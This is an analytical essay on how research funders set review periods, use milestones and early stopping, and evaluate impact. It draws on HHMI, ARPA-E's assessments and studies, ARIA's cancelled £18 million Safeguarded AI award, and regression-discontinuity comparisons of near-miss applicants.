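Manso's model gives a useful way to think about the length of a review period. Return to the earlier example, but let a scientist make more than two attempts before the funder counts the successes. The new method still works 90% of the time once it has worked at all, and the scientist gives up on it after one failure. The table shows how likely the first try must be to succeed before exploring is worthwhile:

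| Attempts before the review | Minimum chance of success on the first try |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 11% |

A funder who wants people to try ideas with a 10% chance of working therefore has to let them make about ten attempts before judging them, at least in this simple case. Fewer attempts would be enough if the payoff were much larger and the funder could recognise it in time. The number of attempts matters, not the number of years, so a funder of quick computational experiments can reasonably review people sooner than HHMI does.

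For laboratory biology, the evidence favours a first term of around five years, with a lenient review at the end. The Pioneers' results suggest that this is long enough for excellent work, although their papers took longer to appear than those of similar R01 grantees. But it's too short to judge firmly whether the work will matter, because novel papers are slow to collect citations. Azoulay and colleagues followed their scientists for 11 to 13 years after appointment. A funder that wants to end support for poor results would do better to wait for the second review, as HHMI does.

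Nobody has tested these periods properly, because none of these programmes varied grant length while keeping everything else the same. Ricón wants funders to add some randomisation to their decisions. For instance, a funder could choose its grantees as usual, then draw lots to give half three years of funding and the other half six, with the same amount per year. That would remove the selection problem, but the funder would still need many grantees and perhaps ten years to see a difference in major discoveries.

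In the meantime, a funder can talk to its grantees as often as it likes. Under Manso's theory, grantees should get prompt feedback, and the lemonade experiment suggests that the damage comes from the threat of being cut off early. Compensating those who were cut off reduced that damage, which supports HHMI's practice of phasing out its funding.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), however, argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that investors who promise to tolerate failure end up choosing less radical projects. For example, a project might need $1 million for a first test and $4 million to finish. If the test has a 10% chance of success and the finished project would be worth $30 million, the expected benefit is $3 million. An investor who can stop after a failed test expects to spend $1.4 million and should go ahead, but one who has promised the full $5 million should refuse.

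Ricón describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which funders similarly get the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and ending the unpromising ones early. He objects that the model takes the supply of projects as given. Scientists who expect a funder to lose patience quickly may never propose their slower ideas.

The two arguments conflict less when the funder backs a person. In Manso's model, a scientist whose new method fails goes back to the conventional one and does useful work for the rest of the contract. Similarly, seven of the 21 early Pioneers interviewed changed their research plans. A funder that has promised a scientist five years of support can therefore let them drop a bad idea after one year, whereas it might have to keep paying for that idea if it had promised the five years to a single project.

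## Milestones and stopping early

ARPA-E and ARIA usually fund a project with a technical goal rather than a scientist for seven years. They can therefore take the opposite approach to HHMI by starting many projects, watching them closely and stopping those that no longer merit funding.

### What the option to stop is worth

Suppose a funder has $100 million, and each project costs $1 million for a first stage and $4 million for a second. One project in ten would become a hit worth $60 million if it got both stages, and the rest are worth nothing. If the funder pays for both stages of every project it starts, it can afford 20 projects and expects two hits.

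Another funder reviews each project after the first stage and stops those that fail the review. The review passes 80% of the projects that would become hits and 20% of the others, so the share that passes is:

(0.10 × 0.80) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.26

The average project now costs 1 + (0.26 × 4) = $2.04 million, and the same budget pays for 49 starts.

| | Finish everything | Stop after a failed review |
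|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 20 | 49 |
| Projects finished | 20 | 13 |
| Expected hits | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Expected hits wrongly stopped | 0 | 1.0 |

The funder that stops projects gets almost twice as many hits, even though it stops one in five of the projects that would have become hits. These are the slow successes, which look like failures after the first stage. Stopping them is still the right decision given what the funder knows, because a project that fails the review has a 2.7% chance of becoming a hit (0.02 ÷ 0.74). Continuing it would cost $4 million for an expected benefit of $1.6 million.

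The answer changes if slow successes are worth much more than quick ones. In this example, the two funders do equally well when a slow success is worth about 5.8 times as much as a quick one. Above that, finishing every project is better. Very novel work tends to take longer to win recognition, so a funder of long shots can't dismiss this possibility.

The result also depends on the review being at least somewhat able to identify promising projects. If it passed half of all projects regardless of their promise, the funder would expect only 1.7 hits, fewer than with no review. The result depends less on the supply of good projects. If every project after the first 20 had a 2% chance of becoming a hit, the funder that stops projects would still expect about 2.1 hits.

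The example assumes that an ordinary finished project is worthless, which is too harsh. Parkkali (2024), in *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, explains that this assumption matters in the model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, where dropping most projects early maximised breakthroughs but lowered the portfolio's total expected value. Reviews and abandoned projects cost money, while ordinary research adds to knowledge that later projects can use. A funder should decide whether it wants the most breakthroughs or the most total value before it copies this strategy.

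### How ARPA-E manages its projects

In ARPA-E's budget request for 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) describes "strict technical and commercialization milestones" that help the agency move money quickly to the most promising technologies. In practice, ARPA-E's program directors seem more flexible than this suggests.

The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of their 2017 review, describes the routine. Before work starts, the research team and the program director negotiate a budget, a timetable and technical milestones. The average award was $2.3 million, and the first timetables ran from six months to four years. The team then reports every quarter, and the director gives the project a colour:

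- Green means that it is on track.
- Yellow means that it has missed milestones but can recover.
- Red means that it has missed a major "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover.

When a team misses a milestone, the director tries to find out what the team has learned and why it fell short. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team met its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share with any change to their milestones is probably higher, because the agency's database had no separate label for milestones whose target or date changed.

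Of the quarterly ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating the next quarter. An automatic rule such as "two reds and out" would have ended some projects that stayed red for several quarters, then recovered and ran their full term.

ARPA-E's directors ended few projects early. The National Academies count 25 out of 440, or about 6%, though elsewhere the same chapter counts only 234 completed projects, which would make it 11%. The average project received an extra six months and $200,000. The funder in the worked example stops 74% of its projects, so ARPA-E is a poor example of starting many projects and dropping most of them. Its directors put far more effort into adjusting projects than ending them. That may be sensible when most projects last three years or less, because there is often little money left to save by the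 time a failure is clear.

These adjustments make the ratings hard to interpret. A project rated green may have done well, or its director may have lowered the target. The National Academies point out that ARPA-E would have to record why each milestone changed before anyone could work out how the changes affected performance. Keeping this record would take little effort, and it would help outsiders tell whether a director changed a milestone because of something learned or to excuse poor progress.

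About 70% of projects also had at least one change of director, and the review found no sign that this harmed them. A change might even make it easier to stop a project, since a new director has less reason to defend a predecessor's choice.

### Which projects ARPA-E cut

Goldstein and Kearney used ARPA-E's internal data to study these decisions in *Know when to fold 'em* (2020). Staff often changed projects, especially their timetables. The changes were more sensitive to poor performance than to strong, which suggests that directors used their powers more to limit losses than to back winners.

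This is a little surprising for a funder of long shots. If most of the value comes from a few projects, extra money for one that is going unexpectedly well could matter more than trimming ten weak ones. But a successful team may have no immediate use for more money, or may be able to get it from investors.

Projects that had their time or money cut were less likely to produce short-term outputs than other projects that ended up at a similar size. Comparing projects by final size matters because a smaller project would be expected to produce less anyway. So the directors probably did cut weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work. The data can't show how many slow successes they cut, because slow successes lack short-term outputs and nobody knows what the cut projects would have done with their full budgets.

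### Overriding the reviewers

Being able to stop projects early also affects which ones a funder can afford to start. In the worked example, trying a doubtful project costs about $2 million on average instead of $5 million. A director who can stop a project later has less reason to insist that reviewers agree before it starts.

ARPA-E's directors use this freedom. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015 that outside reviewers had scored from 1 to 5. For each program, they worked out which proposals would have won if the agency had funded the same number strictly in order of average score. Of the 165 completed projects in their data, 55% would not have been funded. If the directors' choices had been unrelated to the scores, the figure would have been about 69%, so the directors did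 partly follow the scores.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors were more likely to fund those that reviewers disagreed about. A high score from at least one reviewer helped, and a low score from another did little harm. This makes sense for long shots. An average of 3.5 can come from three reviewers who find a proposal respectable, or from two who love it and one who thinks it can't work. The second proposal is more likely to be unusual.

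Directors also seemed to like proposals that reviewers called "creative", the only one of 15 words that clearly predicted selection after Goldstein and Kearney adjusted for the average score. But even if none of the words mattered, there would be roughly a one in seven chance of finding at least one result that strong.

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and commercial steps such as raising private money. That is encouraging, but the estimates are imprecise. For publications, the true difference could plausibly range from 20 percentage points in favour of the high scorers to 9 points in favour of the low scorers. Goldstein and Kearney also had no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, so they couldn't compare the directors' portfolio with the one reviewers would have chosen. Average results on ordinary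 outputs are also weak evidence about rare hits, which are the main reason to let directors override the scores.

### ARIA's cancelled £18 million award

ARIA gives its programme directors similar freedom. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled the largest award planned for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme.

The programme began in 2024 and set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in settings such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees of safety. One group of researchers would build the mathematical tools, another would develop AI systems that could use them, and others would apply the results. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams would first get three and a half months of funding to write full proposals for the AI work, and then one non-profit organisation would receive £18 million.

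David Dalrymple, then the programme director, describes what happened next in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every new frontier model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this. Many of the capabilities that the £18 million would have paid for now seemed likely to arrive soon without that funding. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told two colleagues that the programme would more likely than not choose nobody.

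One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to them that they could abandon the selection so late, but they quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, who agreed too.

The review happens automatically in the worked example, but at ARIA it happened only because of a chance remark, even though the founders wanted the agency to move fast. Without that remark, ARIA might have put every applicant through a full selection and then rejected them all, or felt obliged to fund one of them.

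ARIA kept the programme and its tools. Nora Ammann, who had become programme director, says in the May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went into a larger and faster effort on tooling. She now wants fleets of AI agents to produce formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. The first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027 and aims to have convincing demonstrations on important systems by then. Its larger aim is for other people to build on the tools afterwards.

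The thesis gives a second reason for the change. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions against mathematical safety requirements. It now thinks timely international agreement has become less likely, so it has turned to making society more resilient.

### Was the award a bad bet?

The cancelled award shouldn't be counted as a failed project, because nobody received the £18 million and nobody tested the idea. It most resembles a project overtaken by events, one of the five kinds of failure described earlier. But here events had improved the prospects for the original technical goal, since other people seemed likely to supply what ARIA had planned to buy. The award had therefore lost much of its counterfactual value, the difference it would have made compared with what would have happened anyway.

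It is harder to say whether the plan was a good bet in early 2024. An award can be worth planning even if there is a fair chance it will become unnecessary, provided the funder can cancel it cheaply. ARIA had spent money on the first stage, and the applicants had spent time on their proposals, but ARIA still had the £18 million. A critic could answer that AI companies were already racing to improve their models in 2024, and that ARIA should have foreseen the problem. Settling this would require a forecast from the time of how likely frontier models were to make the award redundant. ARIA's staff probably misjudged the field if they put the chance at 5%, but they did well if they put it at 40% and planned two stages for that reason.

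The decision to cancel was also a bet that general-purpose models would become good enough at this kind of work without special training. Ammann cites early evidence in its favour. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The speed of progress supports Dalrymple's judgement, although writing software isn't the same as proving it correct.

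However, the £18 million would have gone to a non-profit with strong governance and security, and better models from AI companies don't replace such an organisation. Whether that loss matters depends on how much of the award's value lay in the organisation rather than the technology.

Changing a programme's goals halfway through is also risky, because a funder that keeps doing so can never miss them. ARIA has reduced this risk by leaving the original 2024 thesis online, where readers can compare it with the 2026 version. The hope of building consensus around gatekeepers looks like a probable miss by the 2024 standard, though it is too early to tell by the 2026 one.

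### When milestones do harm

Milestones can spoil research in two ways, and both make the funder's review less informative.

A team that might lose its funding has good reason to propose targets it is sure to meet. Suppose 95% of projects in the worked example pass the first review, whether or not they would become hits. The funder is back to about two hits, almost exactly what it would get without stopping any projects early. It has also paid for the reviews, and its teams have spent a year on work they chose because it was safe. The threat of an early cut-off had a similar effect in Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment.

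ARPA-E's directors have a partial remedy, since they can raise a target that proves too easy and forgive a miss that taught the team something. This works only if the director understands the research well enough to judge when to do either, and has no reason to prefer green ratings. *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026) reports that a second National Academies review recommended in August 2026 that ARPA-E create performance measures that reward risk-taking and publish more of the lessons from projects that missed their milestones.

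The other harm comes from setting a precise target before anyone knows what the right one is. The 2017 review warned that milestones for attracting investment could burden a technology at an early stage, when nobody knows if it works. The team may spend its time pleasing investors, and the director may stop a promising idea for failing a test that had little to do with its promise. This resembles the review that passed half of all projects regardless of merit, which left the funder worse off than having no review.

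### Which work suits which approach

Stopping early makes the most sense when a cheap test can soon separate promising projects from hopeless ones. ARPA-E's BEEST program, for example, wanted electric-vehicle batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour, at a time when typical systems cost $800 to $1,200. A team can measure how much energy a prototype stores and estimate what it would cost to make. If a new chemistry falls far short after a year and nobody can suggest a remedy, the director learns a lot from that failure.

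Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues similarly think the ARPA model suits research with a definite mission, on technologies at the start of an S-curve, the common pattern in which performance improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off. A biologist trying to understand how a cell works often has no measure of progress like watt-hours per kilogram, and the most valuable finding may be one that nobody was looking for. HHMI's long terms fit that work better. ARPA-E itself is now trying a looser approach with FASTER, launched in December 2026, which aims to speed up funding decisions for exploratory research outside its established programs, according to *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies* (Patel, 2026).

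A single programme can need both approaches. In Safeguarded AI, some researchers are looking for a common mathematical language that could describe systems as different as software, power grids and neural networks. Ammann calls the work on theory and infrastructure "long-horizon technical bets", and a quarterly target for the theory would probably be either trivial or arbitrary. The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team of attackers tries to break each system they build. If the attackers keep getting in, ARIA will have a good reason to stop funding the work within months, but it would learn almost nothing from the theorists having nothing usable after eight weeks.

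## Early signs of success and what would have happened anyway

A project can meet every milestone and still take decades to change anything outside the laboratory. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) illustrates this with the history of data storage. Around 1970, magnetic disks were improving so quickly that they seemed about to store more information per dollar than printed paper. Progress then slowed for 15 years, and by the mid-1980s magnetic tape seemed to have stalled too. Disks and tape had both overtaken paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development, but punch cards never did.

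A funder can't wait 40 years to decide what to fund next, so it relies on interim signs, which are early results that should predict the eventual outcome. Doctors similarly use blood pressure to predict the risk of a heart attack. But Goodhart's law applies to interim signs as much as to forecasting scores, so a sign may become a worse predictor once researchers are rewarded for achieving it.

### Five interim signs

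The White House budget office, OMB, lists the "key early indicators" that ARPA-E tracks: private follow-on funding, new companies, partnerships with other government agencies, publications, inventions and patents. The list doesn't include adoption, which is closer to a real outcome than any of these.

| Sign | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Papers: published research | Other researchers think the result is sound, and may build on it | A team can split one result into several papers or choose safe topics |
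| Patents: legal rights to stop others from using an invention | The team has invented something new | A team can file several patents on one invention, or patent something useless |
| Follow-on funding: money a project gets from others after its first grant | Someone else thinks the project is promising | The funder can pick projects that were about to raise money anyway |
| New companies | Someone is trying to turn the result into a product | Starting a company is much easier than selling anything |
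| Adoption: use of the result outside the project | The result is useful to somebody | A trial customer may not stay, and a subsidised one may not pay full price |

In *Scientific Grant Funding*, Azoulay and Li (2022) report that publication and citation counts are correlated with later breakthroughs, and that over 40% of NIH grants produce research that a private-sector patent cites. But the typical gap between a paper and its citation in a patent is nearly ten years.

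Patents are also slow. ARPA-E's projects took four years on average to get one, longer than most of the projects lasted. Norman Augustine, who chaired the panel that proposed the agency, says in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* (2020) that some places file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss. Some large companies avoid patents because they reveal what the company is working on. Azoulay and Li add that when China promoted patenting, people seem to have patented unimportant work.

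Follow-on funding is harder to fake because investors are risking their own money, but investors can also be wrong. In 2020 ARPA-E awarded $19.9 million to Natron Energy, a maker of sodium-ion batteries, under a program that helps earlier grantees commercialize their technology. In 2024 Natron announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory. According to Grist, investors lost interest in electric vehicles after Donald Trump's re-election, and Natron couldn't raise the money for the factory. The company closed in 2025. Anyone reviewing ARPA-E's portfolio a year earlier would probably have counted Natron as a success.

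The number of new companies depends heavily on who gets the grants. In the 2017 assessment, all 20 companies that formed after ARPA-E funding came out of university projects. A funder could therefore raise its count by giving more money to universities and less to existing firms, even if the firms were better at getting products to market. Later outcomes can be misleading too. David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, told Physics Today that an acquisition is more often a sign of failure, though funders usually count it as a success. A company that gives up can usually sell its technology, but for far less than it spent.

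Adoption is the best of the five signs but usually the last to appear. Licences are a partial substitute. ARPA-E's project teams had 468 by early 2026, but a licence only gives someone permission to use an invention. The National Academies suggest looking at revenue from products or licensed patents, which would at least show that someone was paying for them.

Azoulay and Li list seven requirements for a good measure, taken from the economist Adam Jaffe. The measure should contain little random noise, and its errors should be unrelated to anything else of interest. Its relationship to the real outcome should have a known form, stay the same over time and hold in different places. It should be hard to manipulate, and it should work for a single project as well as a whole agency. Azoulay and Li think that most of the usual measures, and perhaps all, fail at least one of these requirements,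 and they recommend collecting several measures. That helps if they have different weaknesses, but a funder that picks companies already on their way to success will look good on most of them.

### The 2017 assessment

Congress ordered the first outside review of ARPA-E, and a National Academies committee carried it out. The committee had to judge how the agency was run, what its projects had achieved in its first six years, and whether it was on course to meet its legal goals. These included lower energy imports, lower emissions, better energy efficiency and a continued American lead in energy technology. The committee did not compare ARPA-E's benefits with its costs, or with other uses of the money, because the necessary data didn't exist.

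The committee studied agency records, consulted staff and attended ARPA-E's events. It also wrote case studies of one semiconductor program, a group of electricity storage projects and ten individual projects, some of which ARPA-E had cancelled. For the statistics, it used an outside consultant, Anna Goldstein, who compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other parts of the Energy Department: the Office of Science, which mainly funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work.

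| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards that led to a paper | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards that led to a patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's awards were larger and somewhat longer than the Office of Science's. After Goldstein adjusted for these and other differences, projects funded by the two agencies produced papers at the same rate. ARPA-E's projects still led EERE's in both papers and patents after the adjustment. A quarter of ARPA-E's projects had received follow-on funding.

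The committee thought it was far too early to expect ARPA-E to have transformed energy markets. New energy technologies usually need decades to reach wide use, and the agency had only about three years of completed projects. The committee said a review of so short a record can't reach strong conclusions unless an agency is doing very badly, and it found no sign that ARPA-E was. This is a modest endorsement, since a mediocre agency could have received it too. The committee also warned that pressure to show quick successes could harm the agency.

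The case studies revealed a problem that the counts would not have shown. The semiconductor program, SWITCHES, funded 14 projects on materials that might outperform silicon in power electronics. The committee approved of the mix of projects but noticed that most of the big manufacturers weren't involved, so there might be no company ready to make the devices even if the research succeeded. A funder can check whether manufacturers are involved long before there are any sales to count.

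The committee was more critical of how ARPA-E measured itself. The agency kept detailed records of each project's progress towards its milestones but was much less thorough in tracking papers, patents and later funding. The committee thought these traditional measures were "poorly suited" to evaluating ARPA-E in any case. It recommended a framework to connect each program's technical goals to early results, and those results to the agency's national goals. For a battery program, the framework might link energy stored per kilogram to a manufacturer's licence, then to cars sold and finally to oil saved. ARPA-E would have to follow its grantees for at least ten years after their funding ended.

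Arati Prabhakar, who then ran DARPA, was more pessimistic. She told the committee there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency of this kind. The committee agreed that every measure was imperfect, but said ARPA-E could hardly go without metrics because energy spending gets more scrutiny than defence spending.

### ARPA-E's figures in 2026

The DOE Office of Inspector General (2026) puts ARPA-E's total funding at $4.21 billion for more than 1,700 projects. The early signs have grown enormously since the first review:

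| | 2015–16 | March 2026 | August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 74 | 1,240 | over 1,400 |
| New companies | 36 | 173 | 181 |
| Private follow-on funding | $1.25 billion | $15.2 billion | nearly $20 billion |

The March figures come from AAU (2026), an association of American research universities. In the last column, the patent figure comes from Grist and the others from *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper by C3 Solutions, an advocacy group that supports the agency. Follow-on funding apparently rose by almost $5 billion in six months, while the number of companies rose by eight. A few very large deals or a delay in updating the March figures could explain this.

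Funding totals also depend on what people count. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) cites $15.2 billion from the second National Academies review, published in August 2026, and describes it as money from private equity investors. Grist's account of the same review gives more than $20 billion in "additional funding", which may include other kinds of money.

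C3 Solutions points out that private investors have put in more than four times as much as ARPA-E. Follow-on funding is money that companies still have to spend, and most of it is lost if they fail, so this ratio doesn't measure return on investment. It also doesn't show how much the companies would have raised without ARPA-E. Only 293 projects, about one in six, attracted any of the private funding, which totals nearly $20 billion. Those projects averaged about $68 million each, but a few of them may account for most of the total.

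The second review also looked for effects on other inventors by examining whether patents became more concentrated in a technical area after ARPA-E made an award there, which it called field crowding. About 40% of awards were followed by a significant increase, and just over half by no significant change. If other companies were copying ideas that ARPA-E had shown to be feasible, the increase is a benefit that would not appear in a list of ARPA-E's own patents. But program directors try to choose areas that are about to become important, and some of these would have become crowded anyway.

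Nine years after the first review, the second still told ARPA-E to improve how it measures its wider impact, as Lowry reports.

### Public benefits

Congress created ARPA-E to benefit the economy, the environment and national security. Evaluators have mostly judged it by papers, patents, private investment and how it is organised. One could reasonably object that none of these shows that the public is better off. A company could win ten patents, raise $500 million and go public without reducing emissions.

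These measures may also fail to show what ARPA-E lacks. Its annual budget has ranged from about $200 million to $450 million, which is small for an agency meant to change the energy industry, and it supports most projects for only about three years. It also has no built-in customer. Azoulay and Li point out that the Defense Department both funds DARPA's inventions and buys many of them, whereas companies with a new energy technology have to find buyers on the open market. ARPA-E could therefore be as good as DARPA at choosing research and still have much less effect.

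The best defense of relying on early signs in 2017 was that there was little else to measure yet. The committee had wanted to measure social, economic and environmental effects, but too few ARPA-E projects had reached the market. Augustine thought the ideal measure would be the tons of carbon ARPA-E had kept out of the atmosphere, but considered this "probably impossible to figure".

That reply is weaker in 2026, because many of the earliest projects ended more than ten years ago. Evaluators could now look for products on sale and estimate what each has achieved. They wouldn't need to do this for all 1,750 projects, because most of the benefit probably comes from a few.

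The calculation would still depend on what ARPA-E changed. Suppose a new motor avoids 500,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year, and without ARPA-E it would have gone on sale three years later, with the same sales from then on. ARPA-E's contribution is then 1.5 million tons, even if people use the motor for 30 years. If nobody else would have developed it, the contribution is 15 million tons over those 30 years.

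### Comparison with near misses

The counterfactual is what would have happened without a grant. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators compare recipients with similar people or companies that didn't get the grant. Azoulay and Li give the example of a scientist who publishes ten papers and trains three students in the two years after winning a grant. To say what the grant achieved, an evaluator would need to know what the scientist would have done with no support.

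The most reliable way to estimate what would have happened without funding is to choose winners at random from a pool of acceptable applicants, so that winners and losers differ only by chance. Few funders do this. The next best method is usually to compare winners with applicants who almost got funding.

Suppose a funder scores start-ups and gives a grant to every one that scores 70 or more. The table shows how many raised venture capital in the next five years, with the same number of start-ups in each row:

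| Score | Grant | Raised venture capital |
|---|---|---|
| 50–54 | No | 6% |
| 55–59 | No | 8% |
| 60–64 | No | 10% |
| 65–69 | No | 12% |
| 70–74 | Yes | 20% |
| 75–79 | Yes | 22% |
| 80–84 | Yes | 24% |
| 85–89 | Yes | 26% |

Overall, 23% of the funded start-ups raised money, compared with 9% of the rejected ones. The grants account for only part of this gap, because start-ups with higher scores did better even without a grant. Among the rejected start-ups, the share that raised money rises by two percentage points per row. At that rate, about 14% of the start-ups in the 70–74 row would probably have raised money without a grant. The actual figure was 20%, which suggests that the grant added about six points.

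This method is called regression discontinuity. The evaluator fits one line to the results below the cutoff and another to the results above it, then measures the jump between them:

effect at the cutoff = average result just above it − average result just below it

The method assumes that applicants just above and just below the cutoff are alike except for the grant. That would be false if staff raised their favourites' scores to get them over the cutoff. If many of those who just missed it find money elsewhere, the estimate measures the grant's benefit compared with that other funding, rather than with no funding.

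ARPA-E has no such cutoff, because its program directors can override the reviewers. Evaluators therefore have to adjust for whatever differences they can see between applicants. In *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026) matched scientists who had energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. After the award, the funded scientists published work closer to the grant's topic, and the shift was largest for ARPA-E. So ARPA-E seems to change what scientists work on. To know whether the change was worthwhile, evaluators would also need to know the value of the work those scientists would otherwise have done.

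### ARPA-E's first start-ups

*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with 1,262 other American clean-technology companies of a similar age. Some of these other companies had applied to ARPA-E and been rejected, some had EERE funding, and the rest fell into neither group. The comparisons adjusted for each company's age, technology, earlier patents and earlier venture capital.

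| ARPA-E start-ups compared with | Patents | Venture capital, survival, and sale or stock market listing |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | More | Better |
| EERE start-ups | More | No clear difference |
| Other clean-technology start-ups | About twice as many | No clear difference |

The result for patents is fairly solid. ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at 1.5 to 3.2 times the expected rate, allowing for the margin of error. Rejected applicants filed no more than other companies, so the higher rate isn't simply because inventive companies apply to ARPA-E. Start-ups funded by EERE didn't file more either, so government money alone doesn't explain the difference.

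But ARPA-E's directors may have picked companies that would have filed more patents anyway, for reasons that don't appear in the data. Grantees also have a strong incentive to file patents, because ARPA-E celebrates them and its directors can change or end an award. Some of the extra patents may therefore reflect more filing rather than more invention.

The business results are much less certain. After 2010, 52% of the ARPA-E start-ups raised venture capital, compared with 40% of the other clean-technology start-ups. After the adjustments, they could plausibly have raised anywhere from 0.7 to 5.1 times as much as similar companies. A large benefit is therefore possible, but the study doesn't show one. The ARPA-E start-ups had twice as many patents but no clear gain in investment, which is a good reason not to treat patents as evidence of commercial success.

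ARPA-E looks much better in the comparison with rejected applicants. The rejected companies in that comparison raised about a tenth as much venture capital as similar companies that hadn't applied. Goldstein and colleagues treat them as near misses because ARPA-E had publicly listed them as "encouraged" applicants, a label it gave to only 18% of the 565 applications it rejected.

However, they weren't very similar to the winners. Only 18% had raised venture capital before 2010 and 38% had filed a patent, compared with 56% of the winners in both cases. Joining the list was also voluntary. ARPA-E published it to help applicants make useful connections, so a company that already had plenty of investors would have had less reason to join. The gap therefore probably overstates the awards' effect.

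The comparison with companies that never applied may instead understate the effect of an award. If ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky or expensive plans, which Goldstein and colleagues think is possible, those companies would normally find it harder to raise money. An award that helped them catch up with the rest would then seem to have had no effect. The true effect may well lie between the estimates from the two comparisons.

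People close to ARPA-E raised other objections in Physics Today. Danielson had found another $230 million of venture capital that the study missed. The study also left out companies spun out of ARPA-E's university projects, including QuantumScape, a battery company that was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. The study's total of $984 million would have nearly doubled if it had included the missing money and the venture capital raised by QuantumScape, three other university spin-offs and one corporate spin-off. Goldstein replied that the study included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, so that it could compare similar companies. This is a fair answer for a study of start-ups, but it means the study can't show whether ARPA-E as a whole was a success.

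Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, said its job "is not to create businesses" but to do research that might lead to new industries. That is hard to accept completely, because the agency promotes itself with figures for new companies and follow-on funding.

### Howell's study of small-business grants

The Energy Department also supports small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research program, which does have funding cutoffs. The economist Sabrina Howell used these cutoffs in a 2017 study that Azoulay and Li summarise. Early-stage awards roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital and greatly increased its patents and revenue. This is probably because the money pays for a prototype and, unlike venture capital, doesn't require the founders to give up part of the company.

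Goldstein and colleagues found that start-ups with these small-business grants filed patents at only about half the rate of other clean-technology start-ups. This is consistent with Howell's comparison, which suggests that the companies would have filed even fewer patents without the grants, because Goldstein and colleagues compared them with companies of a different kind. An evaluator who had only the second comparison might have concluded that the grants were useless.

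Howell's study provides stronger evidence of cause and effect than the ARPA-E study, but it doesn't show that small-business grants are the better programme. More than half of ARPA-E's start-ups already had venture capital when they won their awards, so they needed less help attracting their first investors. The ARPA-E study also included only 25 of its start-ups, so it could have missed an effect as large as the one Howell found.

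Cohen (2026) reports similar evidence from the National Science Foundation, where companies with small-business grants were more likely than a control group to patent, publish, attract private capital, and be acquired or go public. These are still interim signs. A good comparison group shows whether a grant caused a company to raise money, but not whether the company will do anything useful with it.

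### What near-miss studies leave out

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a grant at the cutoff, where the funder was least sure whether to say yes. Economists call a grant at the cutoff the marginal grant. A government considering a slightly larger or smaller budget needs to know the marginal grant's value. If it is considering closing the agency, it needs to know the value of all the grants, which can be very different.

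Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, and a hit is worth 1,000. Ninety go to proposals well above the cutoff, each with a 2% chance of a hit. The other ten go to proposals just above it, each with a 0.2% chance. None of the 100 could succeed without the money. The ten grants near the cutoff are worth an average of 2 each, while the average across all 100 is 18.2. A perfect near-miss study would report 2, and a reader might conclude that the funder was wasting its money.

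The error can also go the other way. If reviewers give low scores to unusual proposals, the best long shots may be close to the cutoff, and the marginal grant may be worth more than the average one.

Even a study that compares projects just above and below the funding cutoff is unlikely to include enough hits to show whether the grants worked. If a grant doubles the chance of a hit from 1% to 2%, and an evaluator compares 200 funded projects with 200 that narrowly missed funding, the funded group would produce four hits on average and the unfunded group two. But there is about a 27% chance that the unfunded group would have at least as many hits as the funded one, which would make a very valuable programme look useless. Evaluators therefore tend to measure common results, such as whether a company filed a patent, even though rare ones may matter far more.

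Near-miss studies also assume that a grant affects only the person or company that receives it. Azoulay and Li point out that two applicants may have the same idea. If the grant lets one of them publish first, it will seem to have made a large difference, even though the field would have had the discovery anyway. A study can also underestimate a grant's benefit. If a funded company shows that a technology works and its rejected rivals copy it, the rivals do better because of the grant, which narrows the gap between them and the funded company.

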